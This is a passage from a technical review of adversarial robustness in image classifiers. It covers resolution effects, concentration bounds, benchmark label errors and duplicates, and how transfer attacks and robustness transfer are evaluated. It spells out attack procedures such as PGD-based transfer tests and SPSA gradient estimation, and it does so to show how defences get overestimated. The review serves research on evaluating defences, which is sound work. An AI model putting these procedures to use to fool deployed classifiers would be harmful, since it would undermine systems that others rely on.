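To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. From the smallest to the largest images, d grows 64-fold and √d eightfold. After ordinary training, the networks' sensitivity still grew in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. PGD training weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The test attack was only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about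 a fifth of one brightness step. The experiment is good evidence about how sensitivity scales, but weak evidence about accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255.

### Photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, but a higher-resolution photograph contains new detail, such as the texture of fur. A network may use that detail to classify the image, and an attacker may find it easy to alter.

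In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking large images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels across. They used three collections: vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and synthetic images that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each collection and size, they trained 16 models, pairing each of four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods of cleaning the input.

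They then used PGD to find the smallest successful change to each correctly classified image, and recorded the level of distortion at which the attack succeeded on 90% of them. They measured distortion by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. Enlarging an image by copying its pixel values doesn't change the MSE of a perturbation, since each copy changes by the same amount as the original, so any trend in MSE must have a cause other than enlargement.

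The table converts their results for the most robust model at each size into two more familiar units. The typical change is the square root of the MSE, and the L2 length is the typical change multiplied by the square root of the number of values.

| Distortion for 90% attack success | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, typical change per value | 4.5/255 | 3.1/255 | 2.4/255 | 1.9/255 |
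| Food-30, L2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, typical change per value | 2.2/255 | 1.6/255 | 0.6/255 | 0.4/255 |
| ResynthDB, L2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

From the smallest to the largest images, the MSE needed for a successful attack fell by a factor of about six on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB, while the L2 length rose. Large images therefore seem easier to defend if the L2 budget is fixed, but harder if the MSE is fixed. Fixing the MSE is closer to what people see, because the same L2 length is fainter when spread over more pixels.

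These experiments also undermine the theory that predicted their result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class occupies, using images of up to 96 × 96 pixels. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values grew, which makes U so large that Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The volume estimates are rough, since most of the images they used were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, but the formula's result is far below zero.

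Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the images or the networks are responsible for the trend. The averaging argument from enlarged MNIST points to the networks. A classifier for 256-pixel photographs could always begin by averaging each 4 × 4 block, then use the best available 64-pixel classifier. No attack with the same MSE could do more damage than it does to the small images. Large images therefore can't be fundamentally harder to defend at equal MSE, at least compared with versions shrunk by averaging. (The experiment used bilinear interpolation, a slightly different way of shrinking.)

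Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks can benefit from real detail. They built a 12-class dataset from about 80,000 ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels and made smaller versions of it. PGD training balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the originals than on the smaller versions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2026 experiments, which trained networks differently. Their training attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network, so the network was never trained on the worst change within a fixed budget. Stronger adversarial training might have weakened the trend.

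### How concentration bounds work

Researchers have also asked whether a dataset itself rules out robust classifiers, whatever the architecture. A classifier's error region is the set of images it gets wrong, and an attacker can fool it on any image within ε of that region. If every region that contains, say, 5% of the data lies within ε of most of the rest, then every classifier with a 5% error rate is vulnerable on most images. Mathematicians call this closeness concentration of measure.

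The bound is the answer to a search problem. Among all regions E that contain at least a share α of the data, find the one for which the smallest share of data lies in E or within ε of it:

h(α, ε) = the minimum over E of [ share of data within ε of E ]

No classifier with an error rate of at least α can have an adversarial error rate below h. (An attack counts as a success here if it reaches an image that the classifier labels wrongly. This matches the usual definition as long as small changes don't alter the correct label.)

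For data drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the least data is vulnerable when the classifier's errors all fall in one tail. The lowest 5% of the data lies below −1.645. If ε = 1, an attacker can move any point below −0.645 into that tail, which makes the lowest 25.95% of the data vulnerable. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of the data is therefore vulnerable on at least 25.95%.

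In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated h for real image datasets. They grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything sufficiently far outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, the best region they found contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% were in it or within 8/255 of it.

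The figure from Mahloujifar and colleagues means that concentration does not rule out a classifier with an adversarial error of 18.1%. They searched only some of the possible regions, and a better one might exist, so the figure is not a lower bound on the adversarial error of every classifier.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found a better region by searching for a single flat boundary that cuts off a small share of the images. On artificial data with 784 independent, normally distributed values, where the true value is 25.95%, their method gave 26.37% and the older method gave 89.75%. The table compares the two methods' estimates of adversarial error on test images.

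| Dataset | Target error rate (α) | L∞ budget | 2019 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 11.56% | 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.87% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |

On SVHN, the older method's region already covered 8.83% of the test images, so most of its 10.17% was ordinary error.

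For MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated that a classifier with the same clean accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' network would have an adversarial error of at least about 8.3%. The network's actual error was 10.7%, so they concluded that it was close to the limit. The new estimate of that limit is below 2%, so the network no longer appears close to it.

On CIFAR-10, the best confirmed leaderboard network has a clean error of 6.3% and an adversarial error of 26.3%. Concentration at a 5% error rate accounts for an adversarial error of at most 6.3%, which leaves about 20 percentage points unexplained. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of current networks' vulnerability on these datasets.

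### Why the bounds need labels

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that h depends only on the images. Shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 would make the dataset impossible to learn, but h would stay the same.

The best error region can also be very different from the errors networks make. Suppose a classifier were wrong on the darkest 5% of images and right on the rest. An attacker with a small budget can't darken an image much, so few other images would be at risk. But no training method would produce this classifier, because many dark images are easy to recognise. Zhang and Evans proved that, for two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the error region that is hardest to reach lies at the far edge of one class, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

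They therefore considered only error regions containing images on which people disagree. For each image, they defined:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

If seven people out of ten say "cat", three say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. If three say "cat" and seven say "dog", it is 1.4. A value of 2 means everyone chose the same other label, so the official one is wrong. The votes came from CIFAR-10H, which provides many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

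The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. When Zhang and Evans required error regions to have similar label uncertainty, they estimated a much lower limit on robust accuracy than Prescott and colleagues had. Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain images explain more of the networks' vulnerability than concentration does. However, their limit assumes that errors will be about as uncertain as those of current networks, so a future network that makes different mistakes could exceed it.

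Zhang and Evans also propose letting a network decline to answer when the label is uncertain. Shafahi and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker can exploit such schemes by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" category.

### How much more data robustness needs

Training on too few images can also make a network vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks were much more sensitive to small changes in test images than in training images, and that the difference grew during training and with image size. They saw this as support for *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which found that the robustness gained from PGD training carries over poorly to new images.

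Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In a simplified version of their model, each class has a typical image with d values of +1 or −1, and one class's typical image is the negative of the other's. Each image is its class's typical image with random noise of size σ added to every value. The learner flips the sign of the images in one class, averages all n training images into a template, and classifies a new image by multiplying each of its values by the matching template value and adding up the products.

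The true pattern contributes d to this sum. If noise dominates the template, its values have a typical size of σ/√n, so an attacker who changes every pixel by ε can lower the sum by about εdσ/√n. The attack fails if this is less than d:

n > ε²σ²

Ordinary classification works from a single example when the noise level σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4), where d is the number of values in an image. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to √d, so images with four times as many values require twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better in this model.

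They then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 of different sizes. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy on attacked test images than on clean ones. SVHN was the most informative of the three datasets because its extra training images make it so large. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. On MNIST, adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the amount of data needed, so that amount depends on the network's design as well as the dataset.

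Synthetic images have since made much larger training sets possible. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, ten times as many images of perfect quality reduce the part of the loss that depends on data by an estimated 41% or so. For a network of fixed size, going from 5 million to 100 million images should raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 11 points. This supports Schmidt and colleagues' claim that a shortage of data was limiting robustness, but the gains shrink quickly as the training set grows.

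### Wrong labels and duplicate images

Some test images have the wrong label, and some are nearly identical to training images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. The checkers confirmed 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 test images, 54 in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100. The true numbers may be higher, because nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag.

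In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020), Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

The table sets these faults beside the lead that Wu and colleagues claim over the best confirmed leaderboard entry at L∞ 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed wrong labels | 0.54% of test images | 5.85% |
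| Near-duplicates of training images | 3.3% | 10% |
| Claimed lead over the best confirmed entry | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

A fault that affects both models equally doesn't change the gap between them. Wrong labels matter most when one model gives the wrong official label and the other gives the true one. Correcting the label then means the first model has one fewer correct answer and the second has one more, so the gap changes by two images. Even if all 54 errors in CIFAR-10 favoured the same model, correcting them would change the gap by at most 1.08 points, slightly less than Wu and colleagues' lead. On CIFAR-100, the same extreme case would change it by 11.7 points. Such a case is very unlikely, but a lead of 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 is less secure than a similar lead on CIFAR-10.

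On CIFAR-10, an attack's changes to the images can cause more problems than errors in the original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images invalid, more than 13 times the number of confirmed label errors.

Duplicates could inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks are often far more robust on training images than on new ones. For Ding and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network, the difference was 47 points. If that network handled near-duplicates as well as training images, they would add about 1.6 points to its robust accuracy on the test set. This is a high estimate, since many near-duplicates differ in colour or cropping. A network that memorises less would gain less, so duplicates could also affect how networks with similar scores rank.

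### Reusing the same test images

Researchers have compared models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years. They tend to keep methods that score well on those images, so published scores could gradually become too high even if nobody trains on the test set.

To test whether researchers had overfitted to the CIFAR-10 test set, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that the clean accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 points on these images. The largest drop is more than ten times a typical lead at the top of the robustness leaderboard, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. If researchers had been overfitting, the newest and best models should have lost the most.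 Recht and colleagues think the new images were probably slightly harder.

Barz and Denzler likewise found that replacing the duplicated test images lowered accuracy but did not change the ranking of the architectures they tested. Both results are for clean accuracy, and many of the models were several points apart. For robust accuracy, the closest evidence is a similar trend that Croce and colleagues found on newly collected images. Such a broad trend supports ranking models that are ten points apart, but it can't confirm a one-point lead.

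## Testing robustness with attacks made on other models

A network's score in a transfer attack depends partly on which network was used to make the adversarial examples. If the tested network classifies most of them correctly, it may be robust, or it may just have different weaknesses from the network used to make them.

### How a transfer test works

1. Choose a source model whose parameters are available, usually one trained on the same dataset as the target.
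2. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the source model, within the perturbation budget.
3. Give the altered images to the target model. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients or adjust to its answers.
4. Count the images that the target misclassifies.

The target model should receive images as it would in normal use. Many ImageNet networks, for example, first resize and crop every image, which can weaken an attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks on ImageNet. Adding each target's usual preprocessing raised average accuracy under a basic attack from 86.16% to 87.79%.

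### Which images to count

The success rate of an attack has two common definitions:

success rate on all images = attacked images that the target misclassifies / all attacked images

success rate on correct images = images that the target classifies correctly before the attack but not after it / images that it classifies correctly before the attack

The difference matters most for adversarially trained networks, because they make more mistakes on clean images. The table uses results from *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) for two target models tested on the same 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, all made on one ordinary network. The last column assumes that the attack never corrected a mistake the target had made on the clean image.

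| Target | Correct before | Correct after | Success, all images | Success, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201, adversarial training | 1,282 | 932 | 53.4% | 27.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-L, ordinary training | 1,687 | 937 | 53.2% | 44.5% |

The attack changed 350 correct answers to wrong ones on the first target network and 750 on the second, although the two networks look equally vulnerable when all images are counted.

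*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and defines the success rate over all attacked images. In its tests, I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, succeeded on 36.5% of images against VGG-16, an ordinary network, and on 39.7% against an adversarially trained one. A stronger attack, VMI-FGSM, raised these rates to 70.8% and 41.9%. The adversarially trained network probably misclassified many of the images before any attack, which would explain why the stronger attack barely raised the success rate against it.

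A third definition counts only the images that fooled the source model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. One of its attacks fooled the source model on 92.84% of images, and 66.34% of those also fooled VGG-16, so about 61.6% of all images fooled both models. This definition can give a high score to an attack that rarely fools its source model.

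TA-Bench avoids these discrepancies by using 5,000 images that all ten of its main networks classify correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. However, these images are probably easier than average, so the targets may look more robust than they would on the full test set.

### Why surviving transferred attacks doesn't establish robustness

A transferred attack can give an especially loose upper bound on robust accuracy because it isn't designed to exploit the target model's own weaknesses. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a network with no robustness can score anywhere between zero and its clean accuracy, depending on how similar the source model is to it.

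They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true adversarial error and the error that the attack finds. To measure it, they took four defences whose inventors had relied on transfer attacks and attacked each complete system directly.

| Defence | Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
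| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |

The denoiser is a neural network that cleans each image before a classifier sees it. It had won a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. Its inventors made their transfer attacks on the classifier alone. Those attacks were not designed to produce changes that would survive cleaning, and the denoiser had been trained to remove changes like the ones they produced. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran PGD on it, which reduced accuracy to zero.

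PixelDefend adjusts an image's pixels to make it more typical of the training data, and its long calculation leaves PGD without useful gradients. JPEG compression can't be differentiated at all. For both, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the gradient from outputs alone:

1. Pick a random direction v by assigning +1 or −1 to every pixel value.
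2. Measure the loss at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small number.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ to estimate how steeply the loss changes along v.
4. Average the estimates from many directions, take a step, and project the image back into the budget.

An attack on random resizing and padding that averaged gradients over the random choices exposed weaknesses that the defence's original evaluation had missed. That evaluation had made its attacks on a source model that combined 21 fixed versions of the defence. Attacks can therefore miss most of a defended network's weaknesses even when their source is built from that network.

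Adversarial training held up much better. A CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy under white-box PGD had 51% under SPSA, which fooled it on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. This suggests that the network's robustness wasn't just due to gradient masking, though it doesn't prove that 47% is its true robust accuracy.

### What transfer tests are good for

Transfer tests are appropriate when the threat model assumes that attackers can't see the target's parameters, as when someone attacks a commercial image-recognition service. Uesato and colleagues credit the denoiser and similar defences with real progress against such attackers. But a claim of robustness based on these tests should name the source models and attacks used, because an attacker might find a better source model or train one to imitate the target.

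Transfer tests can also expose gradient masking. If a transfer attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget, the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples. This happened with Stable Neural ODE on RobustBench.

The opposite result is weak evidence against masking. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was more accurate under a transfer attack than under white-box PGD, as expected if PGD was working properly. But a transfer attack from a poorly matched source model would also leave accuracy higher than a white-box attack partly weakened by masking. An evaluator who has run both attacks can count an image as robust only if it survives both, which gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than either attack alone.

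### How rankings of attacks change

Researchers often choose a transfer attack because earlier papers ranked it highly, and these rankings depend on how the papers ran the tests. Li and colleagues made attacks on each of TA-Bench's ten main networks and tested them on the other nine, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They first ran most methods with I-FGSM, as many papers had, and then with a stronger search that randomly alters the image at each step (by adding noise, resizing or shifting, for instance) and uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction.

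The table gives the average accuracy of the nine targets when ResNet-50 is the source. Lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Method added to the search | With I-FGSM | With the stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| NAA: disrupts important internal features | 70.34% | 38.04% |
| SGM: gives more weight to gradients from shortcut connections | 72.56% | 31.97% |
| RFA: uses an adversarially trained source | 47.49% | 43.00% |
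| DRA: fine-tunes the source to push attacked images away from normal ones | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| MoreBayesian: attacks several fine-tuned versions of the source | 63.40% | 27.09% |

The choice of search made more difference than most of the methods. RFA was the strongest of these attacks with I-FGSM, but with the stronger search it did worse than adding no method, and MoreBayesian was the strongest.

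Two benchmarks gave very different results for DRA. In TA-Bench, it made the stronger search less effective, but Wang and colleagues found it the best of the attacks that modify the source model, with an average success rate of 86.4%. Compared with TA-Bench, they used twice the perturbation budget, a tenth as many steps, a different search and a set of targets that included five defences. Any of these changes could explain the difference in results.

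Transfer also depends on the type of target network. Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet networks at 16/255. Besides convolutional networks and vision transformers, these included spiking networks, whose artificial neurons send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which process an image in more detail if their first prediction is uncertain. For attacks made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the table shows what share of the images that fooled it also fooled the target networks.

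| Target | PGD | TI | LinBP | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.86% | 31.16% | 91.50% | 85.40% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 12.18% | 14.18% | 55.60% | 42.50% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.34% | 3.56% | 9.50% | 13.40% |
| GFNet on ResNet-50 (dynamic) | 7.65% | 23.68% | 17.51% | 19.20% |

LinBP, which ignores a network's non-linear steps when computing gradients, did best on all the other convolutional targets, while SGM did best on all seven transformers. TI, which optimises the attack over shifted copies of the image, was worse than plain PGD on VGG-16 but the best of the four on the dynamic network. A paper that tested only convolutional networks would therefore rank LinBP above SGM and would not show how rarely either attack fools a transformer.

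How well an attack transfers between two models depends on which one it was made on. Plain PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 10.20% of the time, compared with 2.34% in the other direction. Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round. Three of their transformers had the same architecture, but attacks made on them transferred at considerably different rates, so training matters as well.

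A stronger white-box attack can transfer less well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50, the source model, on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but VGG-16 on 54.6%. I-FGSM had overfitted to ResNet-50 by exploiting details that VGG-16 doesn't share. An attack optimised until it always succeeds on its source model can therefore still be a poor transfer test.

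### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, which they attribute to papers leaving out strong baselines. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers had also compared attacks that transform the image with attacks that only refine the gradient. Transformation attacks often do better, so beating a gradient attack is weak evidence that a new transformation improves on existing ones.

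Unequal computation is another problem. VMI-FGSM uses variance tuning, which in TA-Bench computes 20 gradients on noisy copies of the image at each step. When Li and colleagues gave a simpler attack the same noise and number of gradients, it did better than variance tuning, and they found the same for two other methods. Wang and colleagues used the same number of steps for each attack but not the same number of gradients, so VMI-FGSM's lead over the two later attacks may come partly from extra computation.

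Their averages also include the source model, on which most of these attacks succeed almost every time. Without it, VMI-FGSM's average falls from 52.7% to 48.8% and I-FGSM's from 27.7% to 21.7%.

All three benchmarks used ImageNet, with L∞ budgets two or four times RobustBench's 4/255. Their success rates can't be used to estimate results on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, but researchers can make the same mistakes on small images.

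### Adversarially trained networks as sources

Awad and colleagues tested whether networks trained to resist attacks are also better sources of attacks on other models. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and took normally trained versions of the same architectures from a public library. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight larger ones as targets.

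The adversarial examples were made with perturbations of up to 16/255, using momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which averages gradients over progressively brighter versions of each image. The table gives the target models' average accuracy, and each figure under attack is an average over 32 source–target pairs.

| Target training | No attack | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
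|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

Attacks made on the adversarially trained version of a source model were stronger than those made on the ordinary version in all 32 pairs with adversarially trained targets and in 27 of the 32 with ordinary targets. Three of the five exceptions involved closely related designs. For example, attacks made on ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while those made on adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it only to 11.95%.

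Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, so a change that damages those parts fools many of the networks. They support this with maps of the pixels that influenced DenseNet's prediction for a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. The maps fit their explanation, but a few example images can't establish it.

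They also warn that widespread adversarial training could help attackers by giving them better source models. For targets with ordinary training, this may depend on the attack. Li and colleagues had already found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a much better source than an ordinary one under I-FGSM, but a worse one under their stronger search. Awad and colleagues tested only MIG, which had an average success rate of 47.9% in Wang and colleagues' review, compared with 77.5% for the best gradient-based attack. Since all of TA-Bench's main targets had ordinary training, its results don't show whether the much larger effect on adversarially trained targets would also disappear under the stronger search.

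An evaluator who used only ordinary networks to generate attacks on the adversarially trained DenseNet201 would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Its accuracy was between 43.50% and 48.70% against those attacks, even at 16/255, but 9.71% under white-box PGD at only 5/255. Including an adversarially trained source would have exposed much of this weakness, since three of the four reduced its accuracy to below 9%.

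### Nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) used transfer attacks in *Beware the Black-Box* to compare defences on two small datasets. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because most of the defences already worked with it, and Fashion-MNIST because it looks very different. They avoided MNIST because they feared every defence would do well on it.

They considered two kinds of attacker. One trains a source model on the original training images and labels. The other, an adaptive attacker, replaces those labels with the defence's own answers, so that the source learns to imitate the defence. Mahmood and colleagues gave the adaptive attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images, and made adversarial examples on each source with six white-box methods. They then measured how much each defence helped:

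improvement = accuracy of the defended network under attack − accuracy of an undefended network under the same kind of attack

Against the adaptive attacker with all the training images, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset, though the seven differed between datasets. Buffer Zones (BUZz), which rejects an image unless several networks agree on its label, improved accuracy by more than 25 points on both datasets. The Odds are Odd, which checks for suspicious changes in the network's output when noise is added, did so only on CIFAR-10. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random series of image transformations, did so only on Fashion-MNIST.

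The same defence ranked first on both datasets, but the others ranked in a different order. With the strongest of the six methods, The Odds are Odd gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10. Its gain with that method, averaged across adaptive attackers with different amounts of data, was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST.

BaRT's results show why a defence may need different settings for each dataset. With the maximum number of transformations, its clean accuracy was about 48% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, this version usually did worse under attack than an undefended network, probably because the transformations themselves made many images unrecognisable to it.

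The eight-network version of BUZz gained 66.7 points under attack on CIFAR-10, but it also lost clean accuracy, by 17 points there and about 16 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains are hard to compare across datasets because a defence can't gain more points than the undefended network loses under attack. They also don't show that a defence resists white-box attacks. The Odds are Odd gained 31.9 points, but other researchers had already defeated its statistical test with a white-box attack.

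## Carrying robustness from one dataset to another

A robust CIFAR-100 network has no outputs for digits, so it can't classify house numbers until someone retrains at least its last layer. That retraining can damage the robustness the network learned on CIFAR-100. House numbers may also be easier or harder to defend against attacks than CIFAR-100 images, so robust accuracy on the new dataset doesn't by itself measure how much robustness carried over.

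### How a robustness-transfer test works

1. Train a source network on the source dataset, usually with adversarial training.
2. Replace its last layer with a new one that has an output for each class in the target dataset.
3. Retrain on the target dataset. The researcher may retrain only the last layer, the last few blocks of layers or the whole network, and freezes the rest.
4. Run a white-box attack on the adapted network, using the target's test images.

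If the network retrains on ordinary images in step 3, any real robustness at the end comes from the source. If it retrains on adversarial examples of target images, it also learns robustness on the target, and the final score combines the robustness from source and target.

Some studies measure only clean accuracy, to see whether a robust source helps with ordinary classification. Others skip retraining and test the network on an unseen domain, which contains the same classes in a different kind of image, such as sketches instead of photographs. A robust source can help in one of these tests but not in another.

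### Clean accuracy from a robust source

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, compared ResNet-50 networks trained ordinarily with ones trained adversarially. They retrained only the last layer and the batch normalisation just before it, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. The table gives clean accuracy on the target dataset.

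| Source | Target | Ordinary source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.76% | 44.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 36.60% | 58.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.18% | 74.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 76.10% | 84.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 79.46% | 94.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.60% | 70.61% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.72% | 93.78% |
| ImageNet | Stanford Dogs | 88.39% | 66.25% |

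The robust network did better than the ordinary one on target datasets that look unlike the source dataset, such as digits, and worse on some that look like it. Terzi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes a network discard details that don't help distinguish the source classes, while a robust network's features retain enough information to reconstruct the image. Some of that information is useful for a very different task.

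Retraining the whole network almost eliminated the advantage of a robust source. Starting from CIFAR-100, the robust and ordinary sources reached 96.63% and 96.60% accuracy on SVHN, and 94.82% and 95.20% on CIFAR-10. A robust source therefore mattered mainly when most of the network stayed frozen, and on SVHN freezing reduced accuracy by far more than a robust source could recover.

A robust source network can also help when the target dataset has few training images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) adapted one ordinary and three robust ImageNet networks to six small datasets. They varied how many target images they used and how many blocks they retrained. With about fifteen random seeds per setting, they trained a total of 14,400 networks. Their best robust source beat the ordinary one on all six datasets. The gains were largest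 with few images, and on SVHN and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

They attribute part of the gain to robust networks relying more on shape and less on texture. Before any retraining, their robust network scored 20.1% on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary network.

In their 2019 work on robust transfer learning, Shafahi and colleagues instead found that a robust ImageNet source led to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary one (88.33% against 90.49%). Utrera and colleagues point out that this robust source was trained with an L∞ budget of 5/255, while their own best source used an L2 budget of 3. The ImageNet results from Terzi and colleagues, who also used an L2 budget of 3, fit the idea that the choice of norm explains the difference. But on a 224 × 224 image, even an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 length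 of up to 6.1, so the L∞ sources may have done worse because their budgets were larger, not because of the norm.

### How much robustness survives retraining

Shafahi and colleagues first asked which parts of a network make it robust. They took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last few blocks and retrained those blocks on ordinary images from the same dataset. Retraining only the final blocks preserved robustness, but including earlier blocks made it drop suddenly. They took this as evidence that the earlier layers act as robust feature extractors.

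They then tried new datasets, retraining only the last layer on ordinary images. The table compares the results with those from adversarially training the same architecture directly on the target dataset. All robust accuracies are measured against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Source and target | L∞ budget | Clean | Robust | Robust, trained on target | Share of that figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% | 39% |
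| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% | 51% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% | 43% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% | 51% |

With ordinarily trained source models, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%. Some robustness therefore carries over, but in these tests it was at most about half of what adversarial training on the target dataset achieved.

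*CARTL* extended the test to networks with more retrained blocks, using 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures below are for a network adapted from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 on ordinary images.

| Retrained blocks | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22% | 25.23% |
| 6 | 86.92% | 25.38% |
| 8 | 90.82% | 18.54% |

Retraining still more blocks raised clean accuracy further but left almost no robustness. A network adapted from CIFAR-10 to SVHN followed the same pattern. Robust and clean accuracy both rose at first, but further retraining overwrote the layers that produced the robust features.

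### Ways to protect inherited robustness

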